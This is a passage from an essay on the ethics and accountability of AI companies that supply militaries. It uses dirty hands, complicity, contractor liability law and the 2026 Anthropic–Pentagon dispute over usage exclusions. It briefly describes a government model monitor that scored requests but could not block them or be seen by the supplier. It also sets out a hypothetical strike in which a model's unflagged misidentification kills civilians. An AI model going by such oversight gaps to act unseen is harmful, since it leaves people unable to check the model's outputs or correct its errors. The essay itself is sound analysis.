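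It is almost as hard to say whether Rumkowski was a politician. He seems to have had Walzer's three marks of one, because he acted in the name of the ghetto's people, was very vain and was very dangerous. He appointed a cabinet, judges and a police force, and the writer Primo Levi described him riding in a carriage behind a skeletal horse, through streets full of beggars. But he was a prisoner whose captors could kill him at any time, and he can hardly be said to have chosen a political life.

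Zaibert thinks Rumkowski was not a politician, but the argument does not depend on this. We can see Rumkowski's dilemma without deciding what sort of office he held, so the dilemma does not seem to come from the office. Zaibert gives the further example of a prisoner who disapproves of the ghetto police but accepts a favour from a relative in the force to save his family. This man may have dirty hands too, and it would be absurd to say the favour made him a politician.

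Rumkowski's authority came from the Nazis, so he had nothing like a public mandate. If he had dirty hands, a person can have them without such a mandate. But his case shows little about how often executives have them, because he could not leave the ghetto, while the head of an AI laboratory can usually give up a contract and lose only some money and influence. Zaibert would answer that dirty hands also occur when the stakes are low and the person is free, but the more easily a person can walk away, the harder it is for her to plead necessity.

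An executive with no government customers could still face a dilemma of this kind. Suppose she learns that some users of her company's chatbot are planning to poison a city's water within hours. She can identify them in time only by reading the private conversations of thousands of users, all of whom she has promised that nobody will do this. If she reads the conversations, she may be right to do so and still have wronged the innocent users.

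### The answer from public duty

On the Machiavellian model, dirty hands come from a clash between a public role and private virtue. Its followers can agree that an AI executive's choice is painful, but they would say it lacks what makes the politician's choice special, a duty to protect the public that comes with the job.

The business ethicist Monge (2014), who doubts that true moral dilemmas exist, argues in *Institutionally Driven Moral Conflicts and Managerial Action* that people do not expect managers to show the impartiality, or the concern with results, that Nagel associates with public institutions. Even a manager who looks after customers, workers and neighbours as well as shareholders favours some people's interests over others', which would be scandalous in a minister.

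A manager's duty to her company also seems too weak to compete with other people's basic rights. Monge compares it to a promise, borrowing an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Someone who misses an appointment with a friend to drive an accident victim to hospital has not done wrong, because promises have limits. Likewise, a manager who gives up a profit she could make only by wrongful means has not failed in her job.

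Some business ethicists want to treat large corporations as political actors, which might seem to give executives something like a minister's duties. But as Monge points out, most of these ethicists want this so that companies will do more to protect people's rights. It would be strange to use their proposal as a reason for letting companies override those rights.

These arguments work well against an executive who says that her job required the harm. They do not refute Zaibert, because the executive who reads her users' messages is trying to save lives, as anyone might, and her reason does not depend on her job.

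The defenders of public duty are still right that a minister who learns of the plot has to deal with it because that is his job, while an executive has to justify acting in his place. If the police could get a warrant in time, she should call them and leave the messages alone. So a private person can have dirty hands, but her defence must include showing that no official with the proper authority could have acted in time.

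### Spattered hands

Executives who supply the military are rarely the last line of defence in this way, and they usually contribute to what others do. Their position may be closer to that of an aid organisation in a war zone. *Between Samaritans and States* (2015), by the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein, studies large organisations such as Oxfam and Save the Children. To feed people in a region that a militia controls, an organisation may have to accept that some of the food will make the militia richer.

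Rubenstein calls this the problem of spattered hands. It arises when someone with mostly good intentions does at least some good, but knowingly but unintentionally contributes to injustices committed mainly by others. Walzer's politician orders the torture himself, whereas the aid organisation robs and kills nobody, and its contribution to injustice is usually less direct and less grave.

Humanitarian international non-governmental organisations (INGOs) are also a useful comparison because they do some of the work of governments. In *Rubenstein's Analysis of the Humanitarian INGOs*, a review of Rubenstein's book, Keskin (2016) notes that in some places they replace the state as providers of health, welfare and safety. They are quasi-state actors, private bodies that exercise some power normally held by a state without holding public office. In Rubenstein's view, this status does not settle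 what they should do. They have to make moral compromises, and they should choose among them mainly by their overall consequences, including ones that no cost-benefit analysis could measure.

Some philosophers would object that the organisation does not have dirty hands. Rowe (2016) argues in *Providing Aid and Foreseeing Harm* that rescuers who provide aid do not share moral responsibility for the harmful acts of others. Walker and London (2018) attribute a different worry to Buth and colleagues, that fear of complicity often stifles debate among aid workers and encourages "moral narcissism". An organisation too concerned with its own purity may abandon the people who need it.

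Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin hold a more demanding view. As *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Causal Efficacy* describes it, anyone who knew, or should have known, that she was contributing to a wrong has a moral case to answer, even if her contribution was small and her act turns out not to be wrong overall. This seems the best starting point, because it leaves room for both objections. An organisation that knows a warlord takes a fifth of its food should be able to explain why it keeps delivering, and it may have an excellent reason.

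### Firms in a country at war

Ó Laoghaire's *Let Slip the Dogs of Commerce* (2023) extends the idea of spattered hands from aid organisations to business. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, more than 1,000 companies left Russia or cut back their operations there, and a team at Yale graded companies from A to F on how completely they had cut ties. Ó Laoghaire assumes that the invasion is unjust and asks whether foreign companies therefore had to leave.

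One argument for leaving is that economic pain would turn Russians against the war. Ó Laoghaire doubts this because of the record of economic sanctions, which work in much the same way. The most-cited analysis, covering 174 cases between 1914 and 2000, found that sanctions at least partly succeeded in 34 per cent of them. Another analysis of the same data put the figure nearer 5 per cent.

The other argument is that companies paying Russian taxes are complicit in the war. If any contribution counts, then everyone who pays tax to a government with some unjust laws is complicit in those laws, and most people do not think they have to stop paying. If only significant contributions count, the argument applies only to a few very large firms. One candidate is the French supermarket chain Auchan, which in 2019 had about 30,000 staff and $6 billion of revenue in Russia.

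Even for a firm like that, Ó Laoghaire argues, complicity does not settle whether to leave. He imagines a poor democracy whose selfish leader will not feed his starving citizens. If a rich country sends food, it may help him win the next election, but it would be grotesque to let people starve for that reason. He thinks that a company deciding whether to leave a country at war should consider four things:

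1. **Knowledge.** It needs procedures for understanding the conflict and the effects of its own actions, including regular contact with its home government and the people its decision would affect.
2. **Influence for peace.** By staying, it might make people less willing to carry on the war, for example by keeping young men in jobs that they prefer to the army.
3. **Leverage.** Leaving, or threatening to leave, might help to end the war justly. In 2002, when India and Pakistan were close to war, American technology companies warned Indian officials that a conflict would drive business away, and this seems to have helped to calm things down.
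4. **Rights.** People may depend on the company for something essential. He thinks drug companies have a strong case for staying.

Ó Laoghaire thinks a company that is right to stay in Russia still owes something, because its taxes foreseeably help to harm people. Pfizer and Merck stayed and promised to give their Russian profits to humanitarian relief in Ukraine. He suggests thinking of such payments as compensation instead of charity. So contributors can also be left with something like a moral remainder, even though someone else commits the main wrong.

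His account fits AI laboratories imperfectly. A supermarket's taxes go into a general budget, but a laboratory may contribute more directly by delivering its model to the people fighting the war. The supermarket also presumably doesn't care whether the Russian army fights well, whereas a laboratory that sells tools to an army wants them to work. If its chief executive supports everything the army does with them, she is a willing partner, and "spattered hands" is too generous a description. It suits an executive who doubts the war, or supports it but objects to some of what her customer does in it.

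### Two conditions for contributing to another's wrong

Monge reaches a similar conclusion from Google's experience in China. In 2002 the Chinese government began to block and slow down Google's uncensored search engine, and Google lost ground to its local rival, Baidu. In January 2006 Google launched a version based in China that left out results the government might object to, and told users when it had removed something. It did not offer its email and blogging services there, to avoid having to give the authorities information about users. The company called the decision "a hard compromise".

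Another business ethicist, George Brenkert, thought that Google was right to go in but had infringed human rights by doing so. That is close to a dirty-hands verdict. Monge replies that the government was violating people's rights and Google was contributing to this, which is also objectionable but can sometimes be permissible. She sets two conditions:

- Managers must intend to keep the firm's complicity to a minimum, and must act on that intention. In many cases they must also work to change the conditions that make them complicit.
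- They must communicate to the firm's constituents that they recognise how important the interests at stake are, and that they are committed to keeping the firm's part in the wrong small.

Wanting to make money, protect jobs or keep the firm alive does not satisfy these conditions. Monge and Rubenstein disagree here, since Rubenstein would judge mainly by consequences. Suppose two companies take the same steps to limit the harm, one because its managers care about the victims and the other to avoid bad publicity. Monge approves only of the first. She suspects the second would do less in practice, and she thinks its managers lack good character anyway. That may be true, but outsiders can check what a company does far more easily than what its managers intend.

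The hardest objection to Monge concerns a company that sells instruments of torture. Its managers could publicly denounce torture and design instruments that hurt less than their competitors' do, and so seem to meet both of her conditions. She answers that the conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient, that helping with some wrongs is much worse than helping with others, and that selling such instruments may never be permissible. These answers are sensible, but they mean that an executive can meet both conditions and still do something she should not.

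### A laboratory in a war it doubts

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a laboratory's model to sort intercepted messages during a war. The model helps analysts warn troops of ambushes and find buildings for aircraft to bomb. The laboratory's chief executive suspects the war is unjust. The reported use of Claude in the war with Iran makes the case realistic.

If Zaibert is right, the executive cannot settle the matter by pointing to her contract, or by saying that war is the government's business and she would rather stay out of it. She has to decide whether supplying the model is the best way to prevent something worse. Its ambush warnings might be a good enough reason, because they save soldiers who did not choose the war. But if she keeps supplying it and a family dies in a bombing because the model misread their messages, then despite her good reasons she would still have to admit that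 she had wronged the family, and try to make amends.

That is a lot for an executive to admit when her model sorted ten thousand messages and she never saw the one that mattered. The people in Zaibert's main examples do the terrible thing themselves or order it. If she confessed to dirty hands, she might exaggerate her part and draw attention away from the officers who chose the target and the leaders who began the war. Confessing would be more fitting if she had personally approved removing a safeguard, knowing that this would make such errors more likely.

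The spattered-hands view requires less guilt of the executive but much more work. She must find out what the agency does with the model, which may mean having staff with security clearances and a right to ask questions. If the agency refuses to tell her anything, she cannot do what Ó Laoghaire asks of her, and that is itself a reason to leave. She can hardly consult the civilians being bombed, so she should listen to people who know what the war is doing to them, such as aid workers. Ó Laoghaire also warns against deciding quickly, because managers seldom know enough about geopolitics to judge a war in a rush.

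She should then ask what leaving would achieve. If the agency could replace her model by the following month, leaving would probably change little, and she would lose the chance to insist that analysts be told how uncertain the model's outputs are. She might do more good by threatening to leave before a war begins, when, as Ó Laoghaire notes, politicians find it easier to back down. He also thinks that companies in countries with strong free-speech traditions, such as the United States, could publicly oppose a war their government launched.

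People who could die without the model's ambush warnings have a claim on the executive, as patients have on a drug company. So if she leaves, she should give the agency time to replace the warnings.

If she stays, Monge's conditions would require her to limit the company's part in whatever she thinks is wrong. She could supply the model for warnings but not for choosing targets, test it on the language and dialects of the people it monitors, and press Congress for stricter rules on strikes. She would also have to say openly that she takes the danger to civilians seriously, although the contract may forbid her to say what the model does. On Monge's account, a firm owes this duty to communicate to its constituents, and Google's users in China were among the people the censorship harmed. Families in the war zone are not the company's customers, but reassuring customers and shareholders while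 saying nothing to those families would be perverse, so the duty ought to extend to them. She could also set aside her profits from the contract for victims of the war.

Greater accuracy may not improve her position as much as she hopes. If the war is just but carelessly fought, a more accurate model means fewer dead civilians, and helping to provide it may be the best thing she can do. But if the war is one of plain aggression, even a strike that hits only the intended soldiers kills people defending their own country, and her model starts to resemble the less painful instrument of torture. So while she improves the model, she also needs to examine her doubt about the war and decide what evidence would convince her that it is unjust. She should preferably do this before the agency comes to depend on the model and the contract becomes harder to give up.

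## The case that these ties dilute accountability

An executive whose model helps plan a bombing is one of many people behind it. Analysts, officers, military lawyers, government officials and engineers at several companies may all have contributed. Critics worry that each company involved makes it harder to find anyone who has to answer for the result.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought writers on dirty hands had overlooked this. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2010) complains that they imagine a lonely leader who gathers the information, agonises over it and acts by himself. Walzer's politician, who orders the torture on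 the spot, fits that description well.

People usually deal with the problem by blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing about the decision, or by blaming the whole organisation, so that nobody in particular has to answer for it. Thompson rejects both and judges each contributor separately. An official is responsible for an outcome if something he did or failed to do helped to cause it and he did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. An official might offer an excuse under either part of this test, saying that somebody else would have done the same thing or that nobody told him the facts. Thompson thinks some excuses remove or reduce a person's responsibility, but that the number of other contributors does not.

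The test also applies to companies. An executive who says that a rival would have supplied the model anyway is making a causal excuse, which is weak if no rival had clearance for classified networks at the time.

A large company involves still more people. *Who Is Responsible for Corporate Wrongdoing?* (Salviato, 2024) describes scandals to which many employees contribute unwittingly, so that blaming each for his own part leaves some of the wrong unexplained. Salviato would therefore also hold people responsible for designing and maintaining the corporate structure that led to it. A chief executive cannot know about every error her company's model makes, but she can decide whom her engineers must tell about the errors they find.

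Braham and van Hees distinguish a "responsibility void", in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Military AI seems more likely to fragment responsibility than to abolish it. When responsibility is fragmented, an investigator who can question everyone involved can still work out who was responsible for what, so accountability depends largely on whether the contracts leave anyone able to do that.

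### Acts that only the public can perform

Other critics object to private involvement even when it is clear who did what. In *Reclaiming the Public* (2024), the legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue that some goods exist only if public officials provide them. Their main examples are punishment and war. A vigilante who locks a thief in a cellar for the length of a just sentence has not punished him on society's behalf, because only society's own agents can express its condemnation. Likewise, they think that every action in a war of self-defence must be the state's own.

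Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, a critical review of the book, describes its account of what makes an act the state's own. Under this account, a contractor may do her job faithfully according to her own view of what it requires, but then the act is hers. An official has to defer to the public's view. Since most tasks have no ready-made public view, he must belong to a community of officials who work out together what the public interest requires, and politicians must be able to guide that community and change its rules.

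Dorfman and Harel admit that a private firm's employees could in principle meet these conditions. They call the case "fantastic", because the firm would have to stop pursuing profit and defer to officials on everything about the task. Volokh replies that they are then objecting to a certain kind of organisation, public or private, and that a government could require the right kind by contract. He also points out that they accept independent agencies that politicians cannot direct. More fundamentally, he doubts that anybody can act in the name of millions of people who disagree. Even when someone tries hard to buy a friend the present she would have chosen, the purchase is still the buyer's act rather than the friend's.

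These are good objections to the theory as a general case against contracting out, but the "fantastic" case is still a useful test for AI companies. Selling the army a tool for summarising documents is not waging war. But a company that decides how certain its model must be before it labels a man a fighter is making one of the decisions that make up a war. On Dorfman and Harel's view, its staff would then have to defer to officials completely, but AI companies show little sign of giving up the pursuit of profit.

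The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli reaches a similar conclusion from Kant's idea that people are free only if no private person's will rules them. In *The Privatized State*, a reply to critics of her 2020 book of the same name, Cordelli (2024) imagines lawmakers whose voters want a law that will create 1,000 jobs. Wealthy donors promise the lawmakers favours for passing such a law, and the lawmakers pass it for that reason. The donors then change their minds and give them nothing. The voters got what they asked for and nobody took a bribe, but Cordelli thinks the lawmakers carried out the donors' will and not the public's.

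If Cordelli is right, an executive who gives the Pentagon exactly the model it needs, in order to win the next contract, is not acting for the public either. One objection is that many civil servants work mainly for their salaries. Volokh calls it an "essentialist fallacy" to assume that the public sector is public-spirited and the private sector cares only for profit. Cordelli does not need that assumption. Since nobody can inspect an official's motives, she looks at the rules of the job, such as a duty of loyalty, protection from dismissal and limits on lobbying, which make it easier for an official to ignore private reasons. An AI executive's rules mostly encourage her to think about private reasons.

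### Each side names the other

A bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan shows how a contract can leave two parties blaming each other. On Veterans Day in 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked on the base for a Fluor Corporation subcontractor, blew himself up near the start of a race, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army's contract required Fluor to hire Afghans, and the military had vetted Nayeb, learned of his past involvement with the Taliban, and approved him anyway.

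The Army blamed Fluor. Its investigators found that Nayeb had built the bomb with tools he did not need for his job, that he had walked around unescorted for nearly an hour, and that Fluor's supervisors poorly understood who was supposed to be watching him. Fluor plans to blame the military in court, according to the dissenting opinion in the case, which FindLaw reproduces. Lawyers call this the "empty chair" defence because the blamed party is not in the courtroom.

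AI makes the same defence possible. Altman has said that operational decisions rest entirely with the military. An officer could say that he relied on a model whose workings he could not inspect. Both statements may be true, so neither is enough to settle who is accountable.

### Secrecy

An actor is accountable only if others can question and judge it. Military AI contracts involve both official and commercial secrecy. The Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies, not companies, and lets agencies withhold classified documents and a company's confidential business information. An agency could therefore refuse a reporter's request for a model's error rates on either ground.

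Secrecy can also end lawsuits. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a case against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary whose flight-planning services the CIA had allegedly used to send prisoners abroad for torture. The court accepted the government's argument that continuing the case would endanger state secrets, and it did not rule on whether the company was liable.

Cleared inspectors and some people in Congress can still watch this work, but a small audience is easier to mislead or exhaust. Cordelli adds that citizens become less vigilant when they deal mostly with private companies instead of public offices. That seems less important for intelligence work, which citizens never saw much of.

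### When courts protect contractors

American courts have long protected contractors that do what the government tells them to. In *Yearsley* (1940), a company hired by the government to redirect the Missouri River built dikes that washed away almost 100 acres of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable because it had acted within a valid authorisation. In *Boyle* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards. The Court ruled that a manufacturer is not liable for such a design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer had warned the government of the dangers.

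The Court has recently stressed the limits of this protection. In *Campbell-Ewald* (2016), it refused to extend the government's immunity to a marketing firm accused of sending Navy recruiting texts to people who had not agreed to receive them. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided in February 2026, a former detainee had sued the company that runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado. He said it made detainees clean without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them a dollar a day for other work. The company argued that *Yearsley* gave it a right not to stand trial.

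All nine justices disagreed. In the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Kagan wrote that *Yearsley* gives a contractor only a defence against liability. A contractor that fails to persuade the trial judge must therefore go through the rest of the case before it can appeal.

Two months later, the Supreme Court decided the Bagram case, *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled when he confronted the bomber, had sued Fluor for negligence. Lower courts had dismissed his suit on the theory that nobody may sue under state law over a contractor's part in wartime combat activities if the contractor was under military command. The Court rejected that theory by six votes to three. Federal law might protect a contractor from a suit that attacked the military's own decisions, but the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did.

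The ruling affects contractors other than Fluor because it also overrides similar tests in other federal appeals courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor ...* (2026). Congress could restore the wider protection by statute, as it has done for contractors that test atomic weapons. The week after the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were poised to reconsider their approach to risk and pricing.

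AI companies could have less protection than makers of custom weapons. The majority in *Hencely* repeated that *Boyle* generally does not cover a stock product, or a defect that the government's specifications did not address. The Pentagon may ask for a model that summarises intercepted messages, but it does not specify how the model should tell one speaker from another. A model with "minimal refusal rates" might qualify if officials had approved that feature in precise terms and the company had warned them of the possible consequences.

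When these doctrines do protect a contractor, responsibility falls on the government, which is fair because the government made the decision. But the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the federal government for injuries, excludes claims arising from wartime combat or from officials' discretionary choices, so the injured person may have no one to sue.

### Constitutional limits

The US Constitution mostly restricts the government, not private companies. *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) concerned a private non-profit that ran public-access television channels in New York and had suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it. The producers claimed that it had violated their right to free speech, but the Supreme Court ruled against them five to four. It held that a private body does not become a "state actor", bound by the Constitution, merely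 because it does something useful that governments also do. The function must be one that the government has traditionally performed alone, and few functions qualify.

Running a prison makes a company a state actor. Volokh notes that US courts agree that inmates have the same constitutional rights in private prisons as in public ones, although federal inmates cannot bring the ordinary constitutional claim for damages against the companies. A company that selected and attacked targets itself would probably be a state actor too, since few functions are more clearly governmental than war, but a company that supplies software for officers to use probably would not be. An AI laboratory can therefore be a quasi-state actor, in the sense that applies to large aid organisations, without being a state actor in law.

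This matters less than it might seem, because the Constitution still binds the Pentagon, whatever it buys. The gap is in what a company does on its own initiative. If a laboratory scanned its customers' conversations and volunteered the suspicious ones to an intelligence agency, the Fourth Amendment would probably not cover the scan, because it restricts searches by the government or by people acting at its request, though other privacy laws might.

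### Dependence on the supplier

Cordelli thinks a government that contracts out a great deal becomes vulnerable to pressure from its contractors and loses the knowledge it needs to choose them well and enforce their contracts. Private companies often pay more, so people who could have supervised the work leave government to work for them. She stresses that these problems come from the scale of contracting, and that judging contracts one at a time will miss them. The published AI payments are tiny by the Pentagon's standards, and none looks like a threat to self-government on its own. But the models would become harder to replace as the department relied on them for more of its work.

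The Pentagon wants many suppliers, but having them does not provide the government with staff who understand the models. Cordelli discusses a similar proposal for welfare offices, in which applicants could choose which of twenty private firms assesses their claims. She argues that the applicants would escape some abuses but would still depend on a private will. Eight AI suppliers might compete hard on price and still all withhold their error rates.

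Cordelli gives contractors provisional permission to continue their work, on condition that they are committed to ending the arrangement. An AI laboratory that accepted this condition would have to help the Pentagon learn to test models without the laboratory's help. That is a lot to ask of a business, but doing it would be good evidence that the company meant what it said about democracy.

Staff who move from the Pentagon to the laboratories add to the dependence. Once officials have moved, Congress can no longer hold them to account as the people in charge. Federal law bars former senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year or more, and permanently bars them from representing a company on particular matters they handled in office, but they may still advise the company behind the scenes. However, some of them are used to answering for their decisions, and a laboratory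 where nobody had ever testified before Congress might handle its public duties worse.

### A wrongful strike

Suppose an analyst at a US military command asks a language model to summarise intercepted phone calls in a language she cannot read. An AI laboratory built the model, and another company runs the platform she uses. Two men in the calls, a militia commander and a pharmacist, have the same name. The model treats them as one person, and its summary includes no sign of uncertainty. A colleague checks the address but not the man's identity, a military lawyer approves the strike on the facts she has, and a US commander orders it. The strike kills the pharmacist and five of his relatives.

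In tests, the laboratory's engineers had noticed that the model mixed up people who had common names in that language. They told the platform company, which never told the command.

| Who | How someone could call them to account | Where the route stops |
|---|---|---|
| The US government | Surviving relatives sue for damages | The Tort Claims Act excludes combat in wartime and injuries in foreign countries |
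| The commander, the lawyer and the analysts | The military investigates and may punish them | An honest mistake is rarely a crime, and the department is judging its own staff |
| The defense secretary | Congress questions him, and the president can dismiss him | Both have to learn of the strike and care about it |
| The president | Voters choose someone else | They vote on everything at once, he may not be able to run again, and the victims have no vote |
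| The two companies | Relatives sue them, or the Pentagon ends their contracts | The evidence is secret, and each company can point to the other or to the commander |
| The laboratory's chief executive | Her board dismisses her, or Congress summons her | The board cares mainly about the company, and she may be unable to discuss classified work in public |

On Thompson's test, the platform company does worst, because it had the warning and could easily have passed it on. The commander can plead ignorance if he had no reason to doubt the summary. So can the laboratory's chief executive, unless somebody told her about the problem. But on Salviato's view she would still have to explain why her company had no rule requiring warnings to reach the people who use its models. Responsibility is fragmented, and nobody in the table can question everyone else in it. Congress comes closest, but it would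 first have to learn of the strike.

A lawsuit against the companies might get further than it would have before *Hencely*. If the relatives argued that the companies had helped with an unlawful attack, a court would probably dismiss the case as a challenge to the military's own decision. The relatives could do better by arguing that the platform company had withheld a warning its contract required. Like Fluor's failure to escort its workers, that would be a failure the military did not order, and a court could consider it without deciding whether the commander chose well.

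The relatives would still have to prove that a warning would have stopped the strike, which would probably take classified documents. They might also have to argue under the law of the country where the bomb fell, since Justice Alito pointed out in his *Hencely* dissent that a court might apply Afghan law to the Bagram bombing. If they won, the result could be unfair to the company instead, which might have to pay for the commander's carelessness as well as its own. Alito noted a similar risk for Fluor, which under South Carolina's rules might have to pay all the compensation even if the military was partly to blame, because nobody can sue the military for its share.

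If the Army had written the software, the relatives would probably have had nobody to sue. The contract spreads responsibility, but it also adds two defendants without the government's immunity. Critics who say that private companies dilute accountability should compare them with the government acting alone, which has a poor record. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after officers mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. The Pentagon first defended the strike, then admitted it was a tragic mistake, and that December decided to punish nobody.

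A company's involvement can also make such cases worse by giving the government a reason to delay its answer. In Kabul, reporters and relatives knew which department to press, and it had to admit the mistake within three weeks. If two companies had been involved, the department could have said it was waiting for them to explain what their software had done.

### Putting public duties into contracts

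Some legal scholars think that contracts can extend public duties to companies instead of diluting them. Volokh credits the point to Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, who argued in *Extending Public Law Norms Through Privatization* (2003) that a government can require companies to meet public standards as a condition of its contracts. Since nobody has a right to a government contract, Volokh adds, companies cannot complain that the conditions restrict their freedom. He advises philosophers who point to a past failure to imagine how a clever official could draft a contract clause to prevent it next time.

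The US government already has several ways to enforce such duties. Under the False Claims Act, it can recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. Whistleblowers can bring the case on the government's behalf for a share of the money. If the platform company had certified that it reported every known defect, an engineer who knew of an unreported one could sue. The Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena contractors' records, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, can often examine them too.

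Each of these has gaps that matter for the strike. The False Claims Act protects public money, so the pharmacist's relatives would get nothing from it. The Supreme Court also held in 2016 that if officials kept paying a company they knew was breaking a rule, that is strong evidence that the rule did not matter to the payment. The Act is therefore weakest when officials and a company are both willing to overlook a problem, which is what critics of these ties fear most.

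Audits may not reach every AI contract either. OpenAI's 2025 award was a prototype agreement, a type exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules. Such agreements normally must give the Government Accountability Office access to the company's records only if they provide for payments of more than $5 million. OpenAI's has a ceiling of $200 million but published payments of about $2 million, so it is unclear from outside whether the requirement applies.

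Freeman's argument shows that AI contracts could carry public duties, and only the contracts can show whether they do. The most useful evidence would be terms like these:

- The inspector general and the Government Accountability Office can examine test results and records of how the military used the model, as well as invoices.
- A company that finds a serious error must warn the commands that use the model, including those it reaches through another contractor, by a fixed deadline.
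- A named official must approve changes to what the model refuses or how certain it has to be.
- The military keeps the model's outputs whenever they contribute to a strike, so that investigators can later see what the analyst saw.

The government blacked out the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 amendment, so it may contain some of these terms or none. The Pentagon could publish clauses of this kind without naming a target or a weapon.

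Clauses also need people to enforce them, and Cordelli's worry about lost expertise is strongest here. An inspector who cannot test a model has to rely on the error rate the company reports. It would help to know how many Pentagon employees can run such tests themselves, and whether the Pentagon has ever withheld a payment because of the results.

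## Who controls military use: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract can limit how the military uses an AI model only if the military agrees. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits, and when the company refused, the government tried to shut it out of federal work. Two federal courts have since ruled on the government's response, one for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon, but neither had to decide who ought to set the limits.

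### Two exclusions

By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users were much looser than its terms for ordinary customers. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, lists weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations among the uses the company allowed. The terms still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

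The fullest public account of the dispute comes from Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts that neither side contests. The exclusions had applied throughout the two years that the military had used Claude. In that time, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and recorded no security concern about the company.

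The exclusions were only promises, because Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and could not alter a model or switch it off once the military had installed it. The government version had a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, the company might never have found out.

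Amodei gave a separate reason for each exclusion. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill, although he accepted in his public statement that the country might one day need fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that lawmakers never considered. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

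A supplier should warn its customer when a product is unreliable, and Anthropic had tested this one. The surveillance argument is more open to the charge that the company was making its own law. If the rules on bought data are out of date, Congress can change them, and Anthropic has no special authority to say what the new rules should be. It doesn't need that authority to decline the work, but it was asking to keep the contract while excluding surveillance.

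### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this demand general policy, ordering officials to write an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

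Emails between Amodei and Michael stayed polite. Amodei wrote on 15 January that his proposals were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Two episodes gave officials reasons to worry. Michael says that in December Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either exclusion. Then an Anthropic executive raised questions with another contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted the operation's legality, its morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

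The December conversation is the more serious of the two. A commander who has to call a company during a battle has lost some control over the battle, even if the company always says yes. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the exclusions, but granting exceptions by phone is still a kind of approval.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national-security systems and may be barred from them. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the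 president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the exclusions.

These threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that the company is a danger and the other that it is indispensable. They make more sense as bargaining tactics, since either would hurt the company. Hegseth did not carry out the second threat, so nobody has tested whether the Act can force a company to provide an AI model on terms it has rejected.

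Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that was trying to dictate how the military fights. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to their contracts, such as bookkeeping.

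Agencies with no role in national defence, including the housing finance regulator, stopped using Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a section of the military code that Congress wrote in 2010 to protect military computer systems from sabotage, and under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the government had never publicly designated a company under § 3252, and its only public use of FASCSA had been against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close"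 to a deal, but none followed.

### What OpenAI accepted

In a post on 28 February about its own agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI named three red lines, one more than Anthropic had: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as those of a "social credit" system. But OpenAI had also accepted the Pentagon's rule that it may use the models for all lawful purposes, and the clauses OpenAI published tie the red lines to existing law and policy.

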